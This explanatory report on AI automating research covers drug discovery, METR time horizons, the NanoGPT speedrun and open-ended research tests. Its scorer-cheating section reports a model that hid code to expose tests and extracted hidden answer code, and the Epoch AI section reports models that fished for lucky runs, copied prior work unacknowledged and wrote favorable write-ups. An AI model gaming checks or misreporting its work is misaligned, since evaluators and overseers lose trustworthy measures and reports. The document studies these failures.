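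Lean can establish that a proof is correct without a human referee, but that doesn't mean anyone understands the proof. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a post on Henry Yuen's website, complains that one of OpenAI's papers spends pages on routine setup and buries the interesting idea, and that the Lean proof gives the post's author no understanding. The problem is much greater with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November, which is millions of lines of Lean. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, puts its length at more than 250,000 pages.

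AI can also help explain proofs. After OpenAI published another proof in number theory in October, mathematicians competed to simplify it, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes. Ben Green of Oxford found a more elegant version through conversations with an OpenAI model and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, shortened the proof to three pages with AI's help.

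### When checking is slow or unreliable

The same models might not do as well where attempts are slow to test. If one idea in 10,000 is good and each takes a second to test, a single computer finds the good one in under three hours. If each test takes a month and a laboratory can run 100 at a time, testing them all takes more than eight years. A model could make up for this by producing better ideas and so needing fewer attempts, but success on problems with quick tests doesn't show that it can.

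Errors in the test make matters worse. Suppose it wrongly passes 1% of bad ideas. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 100 bad ones would pass along with the single good one. If the errors are random, repeating the test on everything that passed would leave about one bad idea. That is easy when a test takes a second, but repeating a clinical trial would cause a serious delay. If the test is biased, repeating it doesn't help, and a search like AlphaEvolve's would accumulate ideas that exploit the bias.

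Some improvements in AI research are much quicker to check than others. A company can measure a new kernel's speed in minutes, which is why AlphaEvolve could improve one. Testing whether a new training method still helps in a full-size model can take weeks and a large share of the company's chips, so the company may get only one attempt.

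## Curing a disease

No one can yet determine by computer whether a drug works. Doctors have to give it to patients and observe the results, which they can do only near the end of development. Developing one drug can take up to 15 years and $2.6 billion, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). AI has considerably shortened the work that fills the first few years. But as of October 2026, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

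### From target to approval

A drug developer first chooses a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease. AI can rank possible targets by combining measurements of diseased tissue with evidence from papers and patents. The tissue still comes from patients, and laboratories still have to test whether acting on the target has any benefit.

Next, chemists need a molecule that acts on the target, reaches it in a useful dose and has few other effects. Generative models propose structures and predict how they will behave, and chemists make and test the most promising ones. Insilico Medicine (2026), a biotechnology company that uses AI for both steps, says it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project and settles on a candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives the usual time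 as 3 to 5 years, so the time saved depends a good deal on the baseline.

The candidate then goes through tests in cells and animals, which show whether it has the intended effect and whether it is too toxic to give to people. AI can suggest experiments and analyze the data, while laboratory staff still do most of the physical work. After that come three phases of human trials. AIAIAI.FYI gives these typical figures, which it takes from the FDA:

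| Phase | Participants | Main question | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it beat the alternative, and do rarer harms appear in a larger group? | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

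Multiplying the figures in the last column gives a 6–7% chance that a drug entering Phase 1 will get through Phase 3, so a developer has to start testing roughly 14 to 17 candidates in people for each one that succeeds. AI can help predict which trials will succeed, but doctors still recruit the patients, give them the drug and watch for harm. If the results are good, the company asks the regulator to approve the drug.

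### Rentosertib for lung fibrosis

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs can slow the disease but don't reverse it. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) calls rentosertib the first drug with both an AI-identified target and an AI-generated structure to reach a late-stage trial.

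One of Insilico's programs identified the protein TNIK as a promising target, and another generated molecules to block it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company went from target discovery to a drug candidate in about 18 months. It then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

The next trial, a small Phase 2 study called Phase 2a, had 71 patients in China. For 12 weeks they took either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that this amount rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the 17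 on placebo.

The difference of about 119 mL would matter to patients if it is real, since *TechBio 3.0* puts the smallest clinically important difference at about 80 mL. But the groups were very small, and the 95% confidence intervals were wide, from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the highest dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. A rough calculation from those figures gives an interval for the difference of about −10 to 250 mL. This just includes zero, so chance could still explain the result.

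The safety results have the same weakness. Most patients in every group had a side effect or other medical problem during the trial, at fairly similar rates. Serious problems affected seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose and three of the 17 on placebo, a difference that could also be due to chance. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

A much larger trial should settle most of this. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in its Phase 3 trial had received a dose. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare rentosertib with placebo for a year, mainly by how fast lung capacity declines. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* notes that the company skipped Phase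 2b, the larger trial that often comes between 2a and 3. Skipping it saves time, but the company is starting its most expensive trial on evidence from only 71 patients.

### Robin and Co-Scientist

Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse, covers more of the scientific reasoning than Insilico's programs, but its drug work is much less advanced. It combines language-model agents that search the literature with one that analyzes data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

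Given the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause it. It chose phagocytosis, the process by which cells at the back of the eye swallow and clear away waste. It then reviewed about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs that might boost the process and ranked them. The researchers tested the top five in cells, and one worked. Robin used the results to suggest a second set of drugs. The researchers tested ten of these, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

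People did all the laboratory work. They also used fluorescent beads instead of the material Robin had proposed for the cells to swallow, because beads were easier to get. Robin outlined experiments but did not write protocols precise enough to follow directly, and its data analysis relied heavily on prompts from experts. Robin could choose its own next step, but it nearly always used its tools in the same order, so the researchers replaced that part with a fixed program.

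Even the size of ripasudil's effect on cells is uncertain. Robin's analysis found that the drug increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. The paper describes the two methods as similar except for a correction for background signal, which proved minimal, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

There is also some disagreement about how original the idea was. Robin had found a paper showing that a related drug helped these cells swallow waste, so part of the connection had already been published. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that FutureHouse knew of no earlier proposal to use this class of drug for dry macular degeneration. The team conceded that the find was no "move-37" moment, referring to a Go program's famously unexpected move. Originality hardly matters to patients, and many useful treatments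 would have looked obvious to anyone who had read the right two papers.

Nature published the work in May 2026. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) reports that the newer version includes tests in human retinal stem cells and a second candidate, KL001, which works through the cells' daily rhythm. Nobody has given KL001 to a person, so it would need the full sequence of safety tests. Ripasudil is further along because doctors already know its side effects, but a useful dose would still have to reach the back of the eye.

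In the same week, Nature published a paper on Google's Co-Scientist, a more general system whose agents propose and refine hypotheses. The system suggested drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, and some looked promising in cancer cells. It also proposed new targets for liver fibrosis. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, is using it to look for medicines for that disease. Google DeepMind (2026) has begun opening the system to individual researchers.

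According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the candidates from both systems still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Both teams said that a scientist would always be involved.

### Robots in the laboratory

If robots did the experiments, a system like Robin could in principle run many rounds without a person doing any lab work. The model would write instructions for the robots, which would prepare the cells and add the drugs, and it would use the measurements to choose the next experiment. Eve, the robotic system that found a possible malaria drug, did an early version of this for drug screening. Insilico reports using an AI-driven automated laboratory to study how blocking TNIK affects ageing cells. Robin and Co-Scientist do not yet work this way. Both Nature papers list firmer connections to automated laboratories as a priority, according to Clinical Laboratory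 International.

Robots can save a lot of labour, but they can't make cells grow faster. In Robin's experiments, the cells had to fill their dishes and then mature for another seven days before a test that took about four hours. A well-organized robotic laboratory could avoid much of this delay by keeping dishes of cells ready, and it could test hundreds of drugs at once.

A bigger problem is that the test measures how well cells in a dish swallow beads. A faster loop would find drugs that improve this further, but they would help patients only if poor clearance of waste causes much of the damage to their eyes, which more rounds of the same test cannot establish.

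### The closest candidates for approval

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and Takeda now owns, is the candidate nearest to approval. In two Phase 3 trials, 69–71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. AIAIAI.FYI expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

If the FDA approves the drug, headlines will call it the first AI drug, but that label is debatable. Nimbus used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the target was already known. Peter Tummino, the company's head of research, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". There is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI has to do before a drug counts as AI-discovered.

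GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma from Generate Biomedicines, is also in Phase 3, in two trials planned for 786 people each. The company says it used AI to make the antibody last longer in the body and bind more tightly to its target. The main results should come in late 2028 or early 2029. Other candidates have already failed. Verge Genomics, for example, used AI to identify a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but it never got beyond an early-stage trial.

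### What would show that an AI cured a disease

Companies most often report how many drug candidates they have found and how quickly. Insilico, for example, reports 31 preclinical candidates, 13 of which have clearance for human trials. Such figures show that AI can quickly find molecules worth testing, but a company could find more candidates faster and still have all of them fail.

Success rates in trials are better evidence. Bilodeau writes that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in Phase 1 but that the advantage might not last. According to AJMC, Insilico's own researchers noted that such drugs had generally failed in Phase 2 about as often as others. This is what one would expect if AI were good at designing safe molecules but no better than people at choosing targets. Few AI-discovered drugs have reached these trials, so the pattern may change.

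Approval means a regulator judged that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Many approved drugs only slow a disease or control its symptoms. Zasocitinib could clear a patient's skin without curing psoriasis, and rentosertib could be a great success even if it only gave people with lung fibrosis a few more years.

Only results in patients can show a cure. More treated patients than patients in a comparison group would have to recover and stay well, preferably after treatment ends. Crediting the cure to an AI would also require a record of whether people or the AI chose the target, designed the molecule and decided which results to follow up. Even then, "without human input" would be an exaggeration, since clinical trials depend mostly on doctors and volunteers.

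### If discovery took no time

Suppose a drug takes 15 years to develop, including four to find a candidate. If AI found the candidate instantly, the drug would arrive after 11 years, about 1.4 times as fast, and testing would be the bottleneck.

Rentosertib gives a more concrete example. AJMC reports that the company finished the first human tests 30 months after it began looking for a target. *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug* gives the dates of the next trial. Ignoring any gap before that trial, the timeline looks like this:

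| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Finding the target and the molecule | 18 |
| Remaining preclinical work and first human tests | 12 |
| Phase 2a, from first enrolment to last visit | 16 |
| Wait until the first Phase 3 patient | 25 |
| Phase 3, up to the expected main results | 37 |
| **Total** | **108** |

If discovery had taken no time, the total would have fallen from 9 years to 7.5, a speedup of 1.2 times. With a conventional discovery time of 4 years, the total would have been 11.5 years, so AI saved about 2.5 years and could save at most another 1.5 from discovery. The wait between trials lasted 25 months, which was longer than the whole search for the drug.

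Choosing better drug candidates would help more than finding candidates faster. If AI raised the Phase 2 success rate from 33% to 50% and nothing else changed, the number of successful drugs would rise by about 50%. Patients might also get their first effective treatment sooner, because several drugs often fail before one works.

### Could AI shorten the trials?

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow but thinks AI could speed them up. His main argument is that trials take so long largely because most new drugs barely work. If a drug adds a couple of months to patients' lives, researchers need a huge study to tell the benefit from chance. A drug that works very well is much easier to test, and regulators already have faster approval routes for such drugs. His example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which by his count took nine months to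 approve.

The number of patients a trial needs to detect a benefit falls roughly with the square of the size of the benefit, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. With an effect as large as zasocitinib's, about a dozen patients in each group would usually be enough to show that the drug works.

Amodei also expects AI to produce cell and animal models, and perhaps simulations, that better predict what a drug will do in people. Developers could then drop bad candidates before trials begin. If many drugs went through trials in parallel, each taking about a year from start to finish, he thinks a few rounds of trial and error would fit within the 5 to 10 years in which he forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress.

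Testing whether a drug is safe is harder to speed up than testing whether it works. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one case, however well the drug works. A regulator could approve a very effective drug after a small trial and look for rare harms afterwards, which makes sense for a fatal disease but much less for psoriasis.

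Some diseases also progress slowly. In Phase 2a, patients took rentosertib for 12 weeks, which was too short to show whether it would keep their lungs from declining. The Phase 3 trial lasts a year for each patient because the main measurement is a yearly rate of decline. Trials of a drug meant to prevent dementia or slow ageing could take much longer. The COVID-19 vaccines were an unusually favourable case because many healthy people volunteered and the virus was spreading so quickly that differences in infection appeared within months.

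Trials also need patients. Rentosertib's Phase 2a trial took 16 months although each patient was treated for only 12 weeks, so most of the time probably went to recruiting patients and waiting for the last ones to finish. The trial enrolled 71 patients at about 22 hospitals, or roughly one patient per hospital every four months. AI could probably help by searching medical records for suitable patients. But if AI also produces many more drugs for the same disease, their trials will compete for those patients.

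The FDA has approved about 50 new drugs a year over the past decade, according to Ghareeb and colleagues. A tenfold increase would mean 500 a year. At present success rates, 1,700 to 2,000 drugs would have to enter Phase 3 every year. With 300 to 3,000 patients per drug, the trials would need between half a million and six million people a year. Amodei's forecast doesn't require this many approvals, since a few outstanding drugs can do more good than hundreds of mediocre ones. But it depends on AI making drugs much better as well as more numerous, and the Phase 2 results so far show little sign of that.

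In theory, regulation is the part that people could change fastest. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) argues that systems like Robin will transform early drug discovery only if policy supports the data, infrastructure, regulation and incentives they need. The FDA has an AI strategy, but *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that turnover among senior officials has made the strategy's pace uncertain.

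Faster regulatory review would save only months. The FDA accepted zasocitinib's application in September 2026 and should decide within about half a year. Regulators could save more time by accepting an early sign of benefit, such as a change in a blood test, in place of a year of lung measurements. But someone must first show that the early sign reliably predicts how patients will do, and for a slow disease that takes a long trial.

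## Tests on research tasks with a set score

Researchers can test whether an AI can do AI research by giving an agent a task, a starting program, and a limited amount of time and computing power, then having a program score the result. They also need human attempts for comparison. Suppose the task is to make a small model train faster. The agent gets a working training script that takes ten minutes to run, a few chips, and eight hours to improve the script. Its score is the training time it saves without making the model worse. Human experts get the same script, chips and time. Without their results, nobody could tell whether a 20% saving is impressive, since a good engineer might have managed 5% or 50%.

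Whether agents or people score higher can depend on the size of their budget. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, released a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench in 2024 and recorded how the scores of people and agents rose as they spent more time or money. According to METR (2026), agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. For example, suppose an agent cuts training time by 10% in its first two hours and by 12% after eight. An expert who spends most of the first two hours reading the code might be behind at that point, with a cut of only 3%, but ahead after eight hours, with 15%.

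METR compares this to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, and a second run adds little because the rest are too high. People are slower but can climb. METR therefore proposes measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and the agent would achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, people achieve more for the same money. The measure would stop working if agents outperformed people at every budget. METR says that if this happened in every part of frontier AI research, many definitions of automated AI research would be met.

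### How METR calculates a time horizon

A saving of 12% on one task can't be compared directly with a pass on another. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a common scale, the time that skilled people need for each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure, which covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and includes tasks from RE-Bench:

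1. METR pays specialists to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.
2. An agent tries each task six times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

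Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

In this equation, p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time. The fitted number α is higher for more capable agents, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are p / (1 − p). At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are 4 and their logarithm is about 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.386)/β).

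Suppose the fit gives α = 1.386 and β = 0.693, with t in hours. Each doubling of task length then halves the odds:

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This agent has a 50% time horizon of four hours and an 80% time horizon of one hour. The 80% figure is more useful to anyone who needs reliable work.

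A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human four hours, though people often think it means the agent can work alone for that long. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate applies across tasks of that length, and the rate on any single task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

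### From minutes to a working week

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. These are four of them:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

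In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a task length of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours. The next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

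At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold a year. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year, based on models from 2019 to 2025. The January version gave doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR then changed the tasks and added newer models, so the November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is not evidence of a slowdown.

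One commentary on the January figures, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scored attempts, and could not keep up that pace for much longer. The November figure does not yet show a slowdown.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. It would not change the doubling time, because it would multiply the old and new horizons by the same factor.

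Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because someone who gives up on a task would have needed longer than those who finished it. The trend would have a more serious problem if METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the error would grow with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

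Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with the shorter tasks. Those that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than those that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal gains in ability.

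### The NanoGPT speedrun

In competitions, the human baseline comes from people who have worked on a problem for months, which avoids one weakness of these tests. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants race to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They may change almost anything about the training method. Each new record and its code are public.

From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. In April METR (2026) sorted these records by how original and deep their ideas were. People had produced one clear breakthrough, the Muon optimizer, which is a method for adjusting a model's numbers. Chinese companies later used it in the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 models. But shallow and moderately difficult changes accounted for a 21-fold speedup, which leaves about 1.5-fold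 for the deeper ideas. Many of the most valuable changes were developed outside the project. Record 12 was 30% faster mainly because the contributor switched to a newly released software library.

Four records credited both an AI agent and a person. The agents sped up calculations on the chips and adjusted training schedules, and METR classified none of their ideas as deep. One system, Station, also found that the compiled code had not been applying a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

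METR points out that the four records look much like recent human ones, so they don't establish that agents find only shallow improvements. Four cases are too few to show a difference between agents and humans. The records also don't show how much the human partners did or how many attempts failed. Shallow changes produced most of the speedup, so an agent limited to them could still be very useful, at least as long as someone else supplies new ideas to borrow.

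In its July study, METR avoided some of these gaps by running six models itself. Each started from record 78, which took about 86 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

To compare this with human work, METR interviewed two of the leading contributors and estimated that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. On that basis, the expenditure horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimated human cost. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would drop to $120 if a 1% improvement cost $1,000 of labour, and rise to $14,400 if it cost $10,000. All these sums are much smaller than the $250,000 of labour that METR thinks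 people have put into the speedrun.

METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes he would accept. He approved about 70% of the ideas and called GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data the "coolest one", but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected some changes that worked only because the agent had tuned them to the exact target error. For instance, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model once the model's error was within about 0.001 of the target.

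Agents have done better on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimizer and a few settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks. The better one, running on Claude Opus 4.7, needed 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. This version probably favours agents because they are good at adjusting settings over thousands of experiments.

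In a wider ranking by Prime Intellect, the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 started from 3,290 steps and reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and Opus 4.8 closed 39%. Models had improved quickly, but people had also beaten the agents' record from May by a wide margin.

A published record can also end up in a model's training data. When METR started some agents from a record set in November 2024, one of them proposed to "apply known speedrun improvements" and named one made after that record. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* deliberately provides some of this knowledge. It gives an agent an old script, sometimes with hints about the next record, and checks whether the agent can reproduce the improvement. This is a useful research skill, but the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can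 discover new improvements.

### When models pass nearly everything

A benchmark is saturated when the best models pass so much of it that their scores no longer show which is better. METR's tasks reached this point within months of the January expansion. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, called the enlarged set nearly saturated. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), the best models of early 2026 could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks.

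Saturation makes the error bars much wider. To find where an agent's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. When only a dozen hard tasks remain, a few lucky passes can move the result by many hours, and the 50% point may lie beyond the longest tasks. Some readers of the January figures suspected this had happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon jumped, while its 80% horizon, which depends on shorter and more plentiful tasks, stayed close to the earlier trend.

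Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. At $150 an hour, four human attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $24,000, assuming everyone finished. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. The human times are therefore least certain for the tasks that matter most in measuring the newest models.

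Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and on information from Anthropic. A speedrun has no top mark, so it doesn't saturate the way a test with a maximum score does, though improvements may become harder to find.

### Agents that exploit the scorer

An agent can also get a high score by cheating. While METR was preparing its speedrun experiment, agents tried to cheat on early versions of the task. In response, METR put the timer in a file the agents could not edit, checked that the model was untrained when the clock started, and calculated the model's error itself.

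The effect on a time horizon can be enormous. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

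| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is sensible for measuring what the model can be trusted to do, but it may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

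### Tidy tasks and untidy work

METR designs its tasks so that a newcomer can do them from written instructions and a program can mark the answer. Real research is rarely like that. A member of a research team knows why the last three experiments failed and which colleague to ask about the data. METR's human testers, like the AI systems, lack such knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

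Passing an automatic test is also a lower standard than doing work that someone would use. METR's *Notes* summarize a study of code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

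METR accepts most of this. It says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's job, and METR itself published the finding about rejected code. It argues that the trend is informative even if the tasks are artificial. In 2025 an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line, and METR has found similar growth in other fields, though the horizons there differ greatly in length.

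Supporters add that the alternatives are worse. People outside the field can understand hours of human work, whereas a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has no natural unit. The AI Futures Project, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". People who discount such trends can also underestimate progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher wrote that her January forecasts of the year's progress in software engineering already felt much too conservative a month later.

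The defence works well if untidy work is harder by a fixed factor. Suppose a model with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks could manage only four-hour tasks in a real research team. If horizons grew tenfold a year in both settings, the model's successors would reach 40 hours of real work one year later, so the benchmark would be early but not misleading. If progress on untidy work is slower, the gap widens every year and the chart is a poor guide to when AI could run a research project.

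Progress will probably be slower on work such as choosing a research direction. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains, and it is harder to apply to this kind of work. TasteVal tests part of this skill by measuring how efficiently models choose experiments. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's staff scored. The staff considered none of them useful, so nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for that skill.

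## Tests of open-ended research

A researcher who wants to know how a model could learn more from its mistakes must decide what counts as progress, which a speedrun entrant already knows. The researcher must also choose a method, design experiments that could show it doesn't work, and judge whether a good result is real and whether someone else published the idea first.

Making these choices well takes research judgement, which many AI researchers call "research taste". It is hard to test because a program can't easily mark it. If an agent drops an idea after one bad experiment, it may have saved a week or thrown away its best idea, and often only an expert in the field can tell which. Tests of open-ended research therefore rely more on experts, and they vary in how many of the choices they leave to the AI.

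### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with something as good as a recent human invention they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes the results.

The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Reinforcement learning usually gives a model only one number for each attempt. If the model writes a program that crashes, it gets a zero and isn't told which line was wrong, even though the computer printed an error message. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how the model can act as its own teacher and turn such messages into much more detailed feedback.

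Epoch AI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run and analyze the experiments, and decide when to stop. The test was scored, so it was not fully open-ended, but the models chose their own methods, and people checked whether the methods were new and the gains were real.

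On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. With equal training time, it achieved 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' own write-ups described the work more favorably. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good. If a method does nothing and chance typically moves its score by about one point from run to run, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model, but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups also included long explanations of mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely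 acknowledged the earlier work behind those mechanisms. Epoch AI found all this by reading the transcripts and checking every result.

By the time Epoch AI finished the study, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither model fully matched the original.

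These two runs provide little evidence about whether the models can invent anything, but they help explain the first result. If a model still falls short when it has the answer, a lack of ideas can't be the whole reason Sol reached only 15%, and some of the difficulty must lie in getting a good idea to work.

### Two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left more of the decisions to the agents. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They then asked the original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, to grade the results as if reviewing for a top conference.

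One question was about the personas, or characters, that a language model can take on and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model's input tables no longer resemble its earlier data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate budget for chips. The researchers fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but did not help with the science.

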